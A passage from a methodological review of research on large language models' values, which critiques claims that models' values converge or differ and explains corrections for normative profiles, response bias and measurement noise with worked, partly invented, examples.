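*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* comes closer to such a test. Nine models answered seven questionnaires on personality, morality and related subjects, five times in English and five times in Chinese. The researchers then trained a program to identify each model from its answers. When trained on four runs in one language, the program identified the model in the fifth run 81% to 83% of the time. Its best results across languages were 78% when trained on English and tested on Chinese, and 73% when trained on Chinese and tested on English. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

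The models therefore keep much of their individual pattern in another language, but that pattern need not consist of values. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable too, and a program can recognise a model by its habit of giving high ratings. From missing answers alone, the program identified the correct model 67% to 78% of the time. After up to five attempts per item, 17% of answers were still missing in English and 9% in Chinese, and the share ranged from 2% to 38% across models. A comparison of only the answered items could therefore use quite different items for different models.

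Language also shifted the scores fairly consistently. The Chinese versions tended to produce higher scores for purity, loyalty and authority and lower ones for fairness. The researchers also tried a second prompt, but about two months after the first, so updates to the models could explain some of the differences.

Huang and colleagues also correlated the scores from English and Chinese versions for each of their ten models. They concluded that the similarity between models was not specific to English. But they used raw scores, so the shared pattern alone could produce a high correlation.

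Any shift in a model's answers between languages needs to be compared with the variation between repeated runs. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire four times each in English, Spanish and French, and compared the shifts between languages with the spread across the four runs.

### Stability across ways of asking

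Chetvergov and colleagues used 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to decisions about AI policy, and asked models about each in several ways. A model rated each prepared response separately, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It later chose between that answer and the prepared ones.

Ratings predicted choices moderately well. Among the 17 configurations with enough data, the median one chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Only ten of the 17 met all of the researchers' criteria for a dependable effect. Option order affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data for that test. Ten favoured the first option and eight favoured the second, by up to 16 percentage points.

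The models preferred their own answers much more consistently. All 17 configurations that qualified for this test did so, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet the values in those answers often differed from those in the models' ratings and choices. For example, GLM-4.7's top two values were stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free-text answers.

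Part of the difference in free-text results comes from the software that identifies values in the answers. One of the five scoring methods found no value in almost half of the answers, and another found several values in 96% of the answers. A change in a model's profile between ratings and free text can therefore reflect the scoring method as well as the model.

The 0.73 correlation between ratings and choices reported earlier also comes from raw profiles, so one model's ratings might correlate almost as highly with another model's choices as with its own. To show that a format captures something specific to each model, researchers need to compare the same-model and cross-model correlations.

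### A procedure for checking distinctive profiles

The first step is to give each value equal numbers of forward and reversed items and to present each choice in both orders. Reversed items need careful wording because the opposite of one value can express another. Rejecting power, for example, can sound like endorsing equality. Meyer and colleagues suggested an easier alternative, reversing the answer scale on half of the items, but nobody had tested it. In their study, reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem.

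Next, the researcher writes several wordings of each item and runs each wording more than once. With 40 forward items, 40 reversed items, two orders of the answer options, four wordings and two runs of each, testing one model takes 1,280 calls. The comparison should include only items that all the models answered.

The third step is to split the data into two halves with different wordings and balance item types and option orders within each half. If both halves used the same wordings, a quirk in how a model responds to one wording would look like a stable value. Each half also needs its own normative profile, because an error in a shared profile would affect both halves and make them correlate.

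The researcher then correlates every model's distinctive profile from the first half with every model's profile from the second half. This invented table shows three models from a study of ten.

| First half | Model X, second half | Model Y, second half | Model Z, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Model Y | 0.42 | 0.62 | −0.05 |
| Model Z | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.15 |

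The diagonal contains the reliabilities of the half-length profiles. X and Y both have fairly stable patterns. Their correlations with each other average 0.44, and dividing by √(0.60 × 0.62) gives a corrected similarity of about 0.71, so they seem to share much, but not all, of their patterns.

Z's profile barely repeats, so its correlations with X and Y mean little. Its answers may be erratic, or it may follow the norm so closely that it has almost no distinctive pattern to measure. The size of its deviations can show which, since they will be large if its answers are erratic and small if it follows the norm.

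If the norm is computed from the models being compared, the correlations between different models will again be slightly negative on average. With ten models and an average of 0.60 on the diagonal, the expected average is about −0.07, which is the baseline for comparison.

Distances provide a second check and show how large the differences are. Suppose the average squared difference per value is 0.10 between two halves from the same model and 0.16 between halves from different models. If the models are about equally noisy, both figures include 0.10 of noise, and the remaining 0.06 is the real difference between models. Its square root gives a typical difference of about 0.24 points per value. If the two figures were equal, the study would have no evidence that the models differ.

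The researcher can repeat the comparison with halves that differ in language (English and Chinese), deployment context, or response format (ratings and choices). Ratings and choices use different scales, so the researcher first needs to standardise each value within each half. A pattern that recurs across wordings but not across contexts is still a real difference between models, but only in the context where the researcher measured it.

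## Checking claims that AI models' values have converged

Several research groups have reported that AI models hold nearly the same values. "Converged" can mean that models are alike, that they are more alike than people are, or that they have become more alike over time. Each claim needs different evidence, and most published evidence is raw similarity, calculated without removing the normative profile.

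### Ten models and 3,000 scenarios

Huang and colleagues found the highest correlations. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values. Five of the models came from American developers and five from Chinese ones, and all were released in 2024 or 2025. A model's profile was the share of its choices that went to each of ten values. Every pair of models had profiles that correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of 47 Americans.

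The researchers' only correction, subtracting 10% from every share, does not affect a correlation.

The human average can serve as the norm here. If two models each correlate with it at 0.99 and have unrelated distinctive profiles, they will correlate with each other at 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Nearly all the agreement between the models therefore comes from their agreement with the typical human choice. They may share something beyond that, but figures with two decimals are too coarse to tell. Normativeness values of 0.985 and 0.995 both round to about 0.99, but they give baselines of 0.97 and 0.99.

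Part of the norm probably comes from the way the options were written. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote an action for each of the ten values in every scenario, and some values are harder to turn into sensible advice. In one scenario, a parent is upset that their ex is about to introduce their three-year-old son to a new partner without discussing it first, despite having agreed to. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, and another is to remind the ex of the family's traditions. Someone who cares a lot about tradition might still choose the meeting because it is better advice. Four of the five versions of the prompt also asked the models for the "most appropriate" action, which encourages a conventional answer.

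### Why people agreed less

The answer options can't be the whole explanation, because people who answered the same kind of questions disagreed widely. Correlations between pairs of people ran from −0.79 to 0.98 across the questionnaire and the scenarios. If each question had one option that almost anyone would choose, people would have had similar profiles too. The models seem to follow the norm more closely than most individuals do, so their distinctive deviations are small compared with the norm, but not necessarily alike.

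The contrast with people is probably exaggerated, however, because the human profiles are much noisier.

| | Each person | Each model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | about 107 | 15,000 |
| Times each value was on offer | about 43 | 6,000 |
| Standard error of a value's share | 2.6 points | 0.2 points |

The standard errors are calculated on the assumption that a respondent picks a value a quarter of the time when it is offered. The models answered every question in five wordings, except Grok-4, which answered only a tenth of the questions.

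Huang and colleagues chose 107 questions to estimate how often a person picks a value, with an error of at most 15 percentage points in the worst case. That margin is wide when random picking gives a rate of 25%. This error matters less for the average of 47 people, where most of it cancels out, than for a comparison of two individuals.

Noise could produce a wide range of correlations even among people with identical values. If all 47 people had the same true profile, and its ten shares had a standard deviation of 5 points, two people's measured profiles would correlate at about 0.78 on average, and the lowest of the 1,081 correlations would be around −0.2. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the average would be 0.56 and the lowest around −0.5. Noise is unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, so some of the disagreement is probably real. But the published range also includes results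 from the questionnaire, where a person's score for a value is based on only three to six ratings.

People were not very consistent either. Five questions appeared twice with the options in a different order, and people gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. That is a kappa of 0.59, taking chance agreement as 25%.

A fairer comparison would give each model its own random set of 107 questions in a single wording and correlate the resulting profiles. The raw results are public, so this would need no new queries. If the typical correlation between models fell from 0.99 to 0.80, the length of the test would explain much of the contrast with people.

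Two models can also choose a value equally often without making the same decisions. For example, each could choose benevolence on 3,000 of the 6,000 questions that offer it, but never on the same question. Checking whether models make the same decisions requires comparing their answers question by question and correcting for the popularity of each option.

The same ten models looked less alike on the PVQ-40. Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at only 0.70 on average with the other nine, while all the remaining pairs exceeded 0.85. Since the models' average correlated with the human average at 0.91, two models that shared only the human norm would correlate at most at about 0.83. Most pairs exceeded that, which suggests that the models also share some differences from people. Part of this apparent shared difference could come from error in the human average, which is based on only 47 people.

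### Utilities that become more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, researchers fitted utilities to the choices that 23 models made between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, then calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of models' utilities. Similarity rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The researchers called this "utility convergence" and suggested that overlapping training data causes it. The models were from 2023 and 2024 and ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

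Any ranking that all the models share affects the cosine similarity, which also depends on the zero point of the utility scale. Pairwise choices don't determine that zero point. When Trhlik and colleagues adapted the method, they set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. This makes different fits easier to compare but doesn't remove the shared ranking.

Many of the outcomes are plainly good or bad, such as receiving $10 or $500,000, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Any model that understands the descriptions will prefer $500,000 to $10 and rank the asteroid near the bottom. A weaker model may follow this ranking less closely because it misreads some outcomes or responds to superficial features of the wording. Models' preferences would then grow more similar as capability rises because the more capable models all recognise the same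 obvious differences.

Noise could produce the same trend, because it lowers the observed similarity between two profiles, and the results suggest that the utilities of more capable models are more reliable. These models gave more consistent answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, and the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Their fitted utilities also predicted new choices better.

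Some models picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. The researchers averaged each model's answers across the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and argued that the models were expressing indifference. Averaging improved the fit. But if a model splits 50–50 on many pairs, its choices reveal little about how it ranks those outcomes, so chance has more influence on the fitted utilities.

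These invented figures show how three different changes could produce the same result.

| What changes between weaker and stronger models | What stays fixed | Observed similarity, weaker pair | Observed similarity, stronger pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normativeness rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | Distinctive similarity of 0 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Reliability rises from 0.4 to 0.9 | True similarity of 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
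| Distinctive similarity rises from 0.24 to 0.77 | Normativeness of 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The distinctive parts of the models' values become more alike only in the last row. In the second row, the models' true utilities don't become any more alike. The observed similarity is the true similarity multiplied by the reliability, following the same formula used to correct a correlation for noise.

The researchers also compared each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score and found that the standard deviation of their utilities fell as capability rose. This doesn't help choose between the explanations. If each model's utilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the standard deviation between models is √(1 − r), where r is their average correlation. When r rises from 0.36 to 0.81, the standard deviation falls from 0.80 to 0.44, whatever caused the rise.

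Noise explains the trend better than it explains the high similarity among the most capable models. Independent errors make two sets of utilities look less alike than they are, so they can't produce strong agreement between capable models. That agreement may still consist largely of the shared ranking.

A researcher could test for noise by fitting utilities separately to two halves of each model's choices, then using the agreement between the halves to correct the similarities between models for unreliability. If the trend disappeared, noise would be enough to explain it. In the published checks, utilities were stable across languages, option labels and ways of phrasing the question, but these checks used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the reliability of the weakest models matters more here.

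Testing for the shared ranking requires a baseline from outside the models, because subtracting the models' own average would hide convergence of the whole group. One option is to ask people to make the same choices and subtract their average utilities from each model's. Another is to compare the models only on outcomes about which people disagree.

The paper includes a test close to this last one. The researchers fitted utilities for 150 proposals on US policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and compared the models with more than 30 political figures and party averages. Most of the models fell close together. This is better evidence of shared distinctive values, because policy proposals are rarely as clearly good or bad as an asteroid strike. But taking opposing positions is part of a politician's job, so most groups would look uniform compared with politicians. A single model,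 Llama 3.3 70B, also simulated all the politicians' answers and may have exaggerated the differences between them.

Overlapping training text also can't by itself explain why larger models are more alike, because models of different sizes from one family usually train on much the same text. Larger models would have to absorb more of what the texts have in common.

### Six themes and one very low rating

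*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) compared 75 models, released between March 2023 and December 2025, with 376 American adults. Respondents rated the importance of 12 qualities of AI systems from 0 to 10, two for each of six themes. Each model answered ten times. The researchers concluded that most of the models ranked the themes in the same order as the adults did.

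| Theme | People | Models | People, minus their average | Models, minus their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Capacity | 7.46 | 9.04 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Social Good | 7.25 | 9.74 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Ethics and Responsibility | 6.93 | 9.81 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Relational Integration | 6.88 | 8.83 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Performance | 6.73 | 9.24 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Agency | 3.55 | 1.79 | −2.9 | −6.3 |

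Across all six themes, the averages for people and models correlate at 0.98. Without Agency, the correlation drops to 0.04. Agency alone accounts for 83% of the covariance, because both groups rate it far below the other five.

One of the two Agency items describes an AI that works towards self-chosen goals "beyond its original programming", and the other describes an AI that sets its own purpose. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this strong wording partly accounts for the low ratings. Milder items about planning or using tools would probably have scored higher and contributed less to the correlation.

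People and the models ranked the remaining five themes differently. People rated Adaptive Capacity highest and Performance lowest, while the models rated Ethics and Responsibility highest and put Adaptive Capacity fourth. With only five themes, the correlation of 0.04 has a 95% interval from about −0.87 to 0.89, and the models' ratings are so close to 10 that there is little room for differences. So neither this correlation nor the 0.98 shows whether people and the models agree about these five themes.

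The researchers subtracted each profile's average from its ratings, which they said would remove a shared elevation that inflates similarity. This lowers the models' ratings by 8.1 points and people's by 6.5, but does not change the shape of any profile. The shared low rating of Agency is part of that shape, so it still affects the correlation.

They were measuring normativeness, or how closely each model's profile matches the human average, so removing that average would not have suited their question. They were not measuring whether models resemble each other beyond the human pattern.

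### Exaggerating the human pattern

Lau and colleagues scored each model by multiplying its correlation with the human average by 1 / (1 + distance), where the distance is the typical difference between the two centred profiles. A model could therefore lose points by getting the order wrong or by making the gaps too large.

Most low-scoring models had the second problem. In the lowest-scoring quarter of models, the average correlation with the human profile was 0.93, but the other five themes averaged 8.9 points above Agency. That gap was 5.5 points in the highest-scoring quarter and 3.5 in the human averages. Newer and larger models were not consistently closer to people. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored highest, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 were near the bottom.

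A regression on the averages in the table gives a slope of 2.1, so the average model's gaps between themes are about twice as large as people's. The models' average is 0.8 points higher than the regression predicts on Ethics and Responsibility, 0.6 higher on Performance and 1.1 lower on Adaptive Capacity. The other three themes are within about 0.2 points of the prediction. These differences are only a rough guide, since the slope depends almost entirely on Agency.

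The exaggeration might come from a habit of using the ends of the scale rather than from stronger priorities. The instructions also gave the two groups different roles, addressing the models "as an AI model" and the people "as an AI user". An assistant trained to stay under human control has an obvious reason to rate self-chosen goals very low.

About three quarters of the models scored above the median person. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so a respondent with very typical answers can be closer to the average than most of the people whose answers went into it. The models' high scores therefore don't mean that they are more human than people are.

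An earlier experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of similarity among models. Eleven models each ranked the six themes 20 times and put Agency last every time, so the researchers left it out and measured agreement on the other five with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.717, which for 11 models corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.69 between pairs.

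On average, the models ranked the themes in this experiment in the same order as their average ratings in the table, while people's ratings put them in a different order. The models therefore seem to share a pattern that is absent from the human average. But the experiment covers only five themes, which the researchers derived from AI models' own descriptions of a well-functioning AI. The prompt also asked about the model's own "optimal functioning", so the pattern may reflect a shared idea of an assistant's job more than shared values in general.

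### Everyday advice

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a common preference in a more practical setting. The researchers tested three models released in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 5,728 two-option dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice from men or women. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad values.

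To calculate each broad value's winning rate, the researchers counted how often a model chose it over each of the other three in dilemmas involving both, then averaged the results. Benevolence & Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models, significantly below Exploration & Growth. The researchers saw this as a sign that AI advice could make people's values more uniform.

They checked for position effects by reversing the options, and about 92.5% of choices stayed the same. They did not remove a normative profile, and they had no human choices to compare with the models'. People might have favoured growth over connection in these dilemmas too.

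The low winning rate could come from the dilemmas that people post rather than from the models' values. Someone who asks strangers about a friendship often does so because it is going badly. The option that expresses connection may then mean staying in an unhappy situation, and a kind adviser might recommend leaving. This possibility is easy to overlook because people usually rank benevolence first on questionnaires.

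Rankings of four broad values also provide only limited evidence that models are alike. If three models ranked four values at random, all three would rank the same value last one time in 16. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from forced choices by a small set of models. Asking people to choose between the same options would provide the missing human baseline. Comparing the models dilemma by dilemma would use far more of the data.

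### A larger comparison with people

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim, that advanced models cluster tightly around a set of values outside the human range. They tested 106 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, with 150,000 queries each. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

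Their main index measured distance by combining differences in averages with differences in spread, so a shared norm did not inflate it. Most models were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other, and about 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in averages. Unless the researchers centred the scores first, some of that difference could come from elevation (higher or lower scores overall) rather than priorities.

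Models' values can all be far from people's without being close to one another, since they may differ from people's in different directions. Zhang and colleagues base their claim of a tight cluster partly on a map that compresses the ten values into two dimensions. The mapping method, UMAP, is designed to keep similar profiles together but doesn't preserve distances faithfully, so a cluster can look tighter or looser on the map than it really is.

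They also report that 11 of 21 representative models had less variance than any country. But a model's variance comes from its own answers to many queries, while a country's comes from differences between people. One person who answered the same questions many times would probably vary less than a whole country too. The relevant figure would be the variance among the models' 106 average profiles.

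### When the shared pattern matters

A reasonable reply to these objections is that the shared pattern is itself important. Someone who asks a model for advice is affected by its whole profile, including what it shares with other models. A person who consults five models that all follow the average closely may hear the same priorities five times, whereas five friends would probably offer five different views, because individuals depart from the average in different ways. Raw similarity is the right measure for this concern, because subtracting the average would remove the shared priorities from the comparison.

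Whether uniformity is harmful depends on the subject. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of models' output, treats uniformity as desirable for safety, where developers want every model to follow the same limits however a user phrases a request. For values and politics, the paper describes a risk that models will reproduce the outlook of Western, educated and wealthy societies. A shared refusal to help with violence and a shared preference for career over family would both raise the correlation between models, but few people would object to the refusal.

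Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) show in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that different models can affect users in similar ways. They asked 200 American adults to write advice about real dilemmas and then fill in a values questionnaire. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The rest read a fixed text based on output from the same three models. The researchers told the models to help participants think without recommending a decision, and the prompt named no values.

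Participants who talked with any of the three models gave more weight to personal values, relative to social ones, than participants who only read the text. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of it came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power and achievement. The effect had shrunk to nearly zero by the next task, which involved no AI.

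The shift doesn't look like users adopting the models' normative profile, which gives power and achievement little weight. Talking through a dilemma with anyone may draw attention to personal goals, and the study can't rule this out because no participants talked with another person. Participants' values moved in the same direction, but neither their values nor their advice became detectably more alike. If everyone moves by the same amount, the average changes but the differences between people remain. Rahman and colleagues therefore provide evidence of a common influence on users, but not that it makes them more alike.

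The reply supports claims about what users encounter. On Huang and colleagues' scenarios, for example, switching between any of the ten models would hardly change how often each value wins overall. The reply does not support the claim that these models share distinctive values, or that training has made newer models more alike than older ones. To support a claim about change over time, researchers comparing successive generations would also have to report how reliable each generation's profiles are.

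## Checking claims that AI models' values differ

Claims that models' values differ need the same checks as claims that they agree. A response habit, a noisy measurement or the choice of items can make two models' values look more different than they are.

### Twelve models apply for a job

In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave twelve models a questionnaire that technology companies use to screen software engineers. Respondents rate their agreement with 216 statements, such as "I am a fast learner", from 1 to 9. The researchers correlated the models' answers with each other and with reference answers that represent what a company wants.

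Of the 66 pairs of models, 48 correlated above 0.7. The other 18 all included Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B correlated with the other models at 0.27 to 0.60. It looked the most unusual because its correlation with the reference answers was only 0.16, but that isn't very odd, since one of two human volunteers scored 0.07.

Fu and Shi connect Qwen3-32B's result to its strong agreement with "negative" statements, the ones the company wants candidates to reject. Most of the other models also failed to reject these statements clearly, but DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with them on average and had the highest correlation with the reference answers, 0.78. The two outliers are therefore at opposite extremes in how readily they reject unwanted statements. They also had the lowest correlation of any pair.

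This looks more like response bias than unusual values. The reference answers are to disagree with "I need to win", "I rarely change my mind" and "I am a perfectionist". An ambitious respondent might honestly agree with the first, but it is hard to think of values that would lead someone to agree with all three and also with "I hold a positive attitude towards change". A habit of agreeing with statements would easily explain all four answers.

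A constant tendency to agree wouldn't lower a correlation if the scale had no upper limit, but this scale stops at 9. Suppose a model's unbiased ratings of six statements are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Adding five points to each, up to the maximum of 9, gives 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8. The two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.65, although the underlying opinions are the same. The second set also varies so little that a small amount of noise would lower the correlation much further.

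The researchers tested two DeepSeek models for a preference for high numbers by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant agreement and 9 meant disagreement. On the negative statements, DeepSeek 3.1 averaged 6.8 on the usual scale and 3.9 on the reversed one. Without a preference for high numbers, the two averages would add up to 10. They add up to slightly more, so this preference adds about 0.3 points and agreement with the statements adds about 1.4. This shows that the model's answers depended on the labels, but only reverse-keyed items, which state the opposite view, could separate a habit of agreeing from sincere agreement.

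The instructions make both the similarities and the differences between models harder to interpret. Every model received instructions to maximise its chances of getting the job, advice to give high ratings to statements about teamwork, learning and difficult problems, and suggested answers to sample questions. Some of the agreement between models must come from following the same advice. Each model also took the test only once, so nobody knows how well Qwen3-32B's profile would correlate with its profile from a second attempt.

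### Values inferred from clinical decisions

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues inferred values from choices instead of ratings in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026). They wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations, and gave them to 12 models and 25 American physicians. Reviewers marked whether each recommendation promotes, violates or doesn't affect each of four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

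These marks count as +1, −1 and 0. For each value, the researchers subtracted the second recommendation's mark from the first's to get a difference Δ. They then looked for the four weights that best predicted a respondent's choices:

log-odds of choosing the first option = wA × ΔA + wB × ΔB + wN × ΔN + wJ × ΔJ

One case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose the alternative has the opposite effect on each value, and a respondent's weights are 0.3 for autonomy, 0.5 for beneficence, 0.2 for nonmaleficence and 0.1 for justice. The log-odds of choosing the hold are then 2 × (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance.

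To turn the weights into a profile that adds up to 100%, the researchers divided each weight by 0.262, took the exponential and rescaled the results. The respondent in the example gets 23% for autonomy, 50% for beneficence, 16% for nonmaleficence and 11% for justice. A weight 0.18 higher than another gets twice the share, so small errors in the weights can produce large differences between profiles.

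The researchers measured diversity within each group as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of profiles. This divergence is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap.

| | 12 models | 25 physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each case | 10 | 1 |
| Average divergence between profiles | 0.100 | 0.114 |
| Cases on which a pair made the same choice | 60–92% | 38–82% |
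| Weight on autonomy | 6–31% | 17–81% |

The difference in diversity was −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.040 (p = 0.69). This measure suits the question because, unlike distinctive similarity, it doesn't have a fixed average within a group. But the interval is wide enough that the models could be anywhere from 56% less diverse than the physicians to 35% more diverse. The result makes an extreme collapse in diversity unlikely, since models with only a quarter of the physicians' diversity would fall outside the interval. But a study with this much uncertainty would need the models to be only about a third as diverse as the physicians to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Chandak and colleagues say that their test does not establish that the groups are equally diverse.

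Noise probably inflates the physicians' diversity more than the models', because each physician answered each case once and each model ten times. A second analysis pulled uncertain profiles towards their group's average, and the physicians' profiles moved more than twice as far as the models'.

The ten answers also distort the study's test of whether weights differ from equal weights. The difference was significant for 10 of the 12 models but only 11 of the 25 physicians. If a model gives the same answer ten times, the test counts this as ten independent answers. A model and a physician who made identical choices would get the same weights, but the model's test statistic would be ten times as large. The test therefore can't show that models have more definite values than physicians.

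Models agreed on individual cases more often than physicians did, although the models' value profiles were about as diverse. Some of this gap arises because physicians gave only one answer per case. Models may also share reactions to medical details that the four-value profiles don't capture, so the null result applies to these profiles and not to clinical decisions in general.

Comparing diversity also cannot reveal a difference that all the models share. The physicians' pooled choices gave autonomy a weight of 44%. All 12 models gave it less weight, and six gave it less than any of the 25 physicians did. So the models seem to vary about as much as physicians do, while differing from physicians in the same direction.

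The profiles of particular models are less certain. When eight physicians marked the recommendations again, they agreed with each other on only 59% of the marks. Using their marks changed the top value of six of the 12 models but largely preserved the ranking of the models by distance from the physicians. The claim that GPT-5.2 was unusually far from this panel is therefore safer than the claim that beneficence is its highest value. The physicians were also volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, so another panel could give a different average.

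### Larger models and reasoning models

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Value Portrait* that models' values differed by model size and by reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. They gave 44 models short replies to real questions, such as what to do about loneliness, and asked how similar each reply was to the model's own thoughts. To find out which values a reply expressed, they had about 46 people rate it and correlated the ratings with the raters' scores on a values questionnaire. A reply counted towards a value if the correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.3.

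This method avoids guessing what a reply expresses, but it produces false positives. Testing 520 replies against ten values takes 5,200 correlations, of which 549 were significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction. With 46 people per reply, chance alone would produce about 220 such correlations.

Han and colleagues found that the ten value scores usually varied more in larger models, which they interpreted as more distinct preferences. But variance measures how spread out the scores are, not which values score high or low. This table shows the published variances for the Qwen2.5 family, along with correlations calculated from the published profiles. Size is the number of parameters in billions.

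| Size | Variance of the ten scores | Correlation with the 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.002 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.108 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 0.249 | – |

The two largest models have nearly the same shape, and the larger one differs mostly in having more scatter. It rates security and benevolence highest and tradition lowest, much as most of the 44 models do. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters therefore made its preferences stronger but not much more distinctive. The smallest model has as much scatter as the 7-billion one but a very different shape, so equal scatter doesn't mean similar values. The smallest model's pattern could be a real preference or a reaction to the format of the questions.

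The evidence on reasoning is similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benevolence score rose from 0.65 to 0.95 with reasoning turned on, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in its reasoning version. The profiles with and without reasoning correlate at 0.94 for Claude and 0.97 for Gemini. A higher average score and a wider spread of scores across the profile account for more than half of Claude's rise in benevolence, but less than half of Gemini's.

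A researcher can test whether reasoning moved both models in the same direction by using regression to predict each model's reasoning profile from its ordinary one, then correlating the residuals. The correlation is 0.42, which could easily be chance with only ten values. The comparison among OpenAI's models is even weaker evidence. The two reasoning models scored 0.72 and 0.82 on benevolence, but they differ from the other models in more than reasoning, and one version of GPT-4o without reasoning scored 0.79.

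The study's clearest outlier, the September 2024 version of Mistral Small, resembles Qwen3-32B. It had negative scores for benevolence and self-direction and a high score for stimulation. The January 2025 version had a typical profile, and the researchers describe the change as a substantial realignment. But the older version gave unusually low ratings, averaging about 2.0 out of 6 across the study's five personality scales, compared with 3.9 for the newer one. It may have answered "not like me" to almost everything, and ratings bunched at the bottom of the scale would distort its profile.

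### Scenarios chosen for disagreement

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the written guidelines that developers use to train models. They generated over 410,000 scenarios by having AI models write requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs.

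Twelve models responded: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each response favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. A standard deviation of at least 1.5 means that at least two models differed by three points or more. The researchers removed near-duplicates, preferring to keep scenarios that caused more disagreement, which left 43,960 high-disagreement scenarios.

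They used only this set to compare the models' values. Anthropic's models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. Even for some values with no clear pattern by developer, one model expressed the value 4.5 times as often as another.

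Selecting scenarios this way makes sense for finding problems in guidelines. All five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 76% of scenarios in a random sample from the full pool, compared with 39% in a sample from the high-disagreement set. But the selected scenarios exaggerate how much the models differ in general, for two reasons.

Selection favours real disagreements over equally real agreements. Noise can also make differences look larger than they are. If the differences between two models have a reliability of 0.5, an observed difference of three points should shrink to 1.5 on average when the models answer again.

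The method of naming values magnifies differences further. Claude 4 Opus read all twelve responses and listed the values each model expressed distinctively compared with the others. This method leaves out what the responses have in common and can give different labels to two nearly identical responses. Claude 4 Opus was also one of the twelve models compared.

However, selection alone would not make five models from one developer lean the same way, because models that differed only at random would disagree in random directions. The patterns by developer are therefore reasonable evidence that the developers' models differ, at least as Claude 4 Opus describes them, but the size of the differences applies only to these scenarios.

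The mix of models matters for a separate analysis of outliers. Zhang and colleagues called a response an outlier if it differed by at least four points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. For an Anthropic model, only seven of those eleven come from other developers, so its response must also differ from those of at least two other Anthropic models. Grok 4 was its developer's only model in the study, which made it easier for its responses to count as outliers, and it was one of the two models with the most. Gemini was also its developer's only model but had fewer outliers, so the mix of models can't fully explain Grok 4's count.

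### One pair of models, two sets of items

In this invented example, two models rate how appropriate eight actions are, from 1 to 7. The first four have fairly obvious answers, and the last four are more controversial.

| Action | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance for a stranger | 7 | 6 |
| Return a lost wallet | 6 | 7 |
| Read a colleague's private letters | 2 | 1 |
| Mock a grieving friend | 1 | 2 |
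| Tell a friend that their partner is cheating | 6 | 3 |
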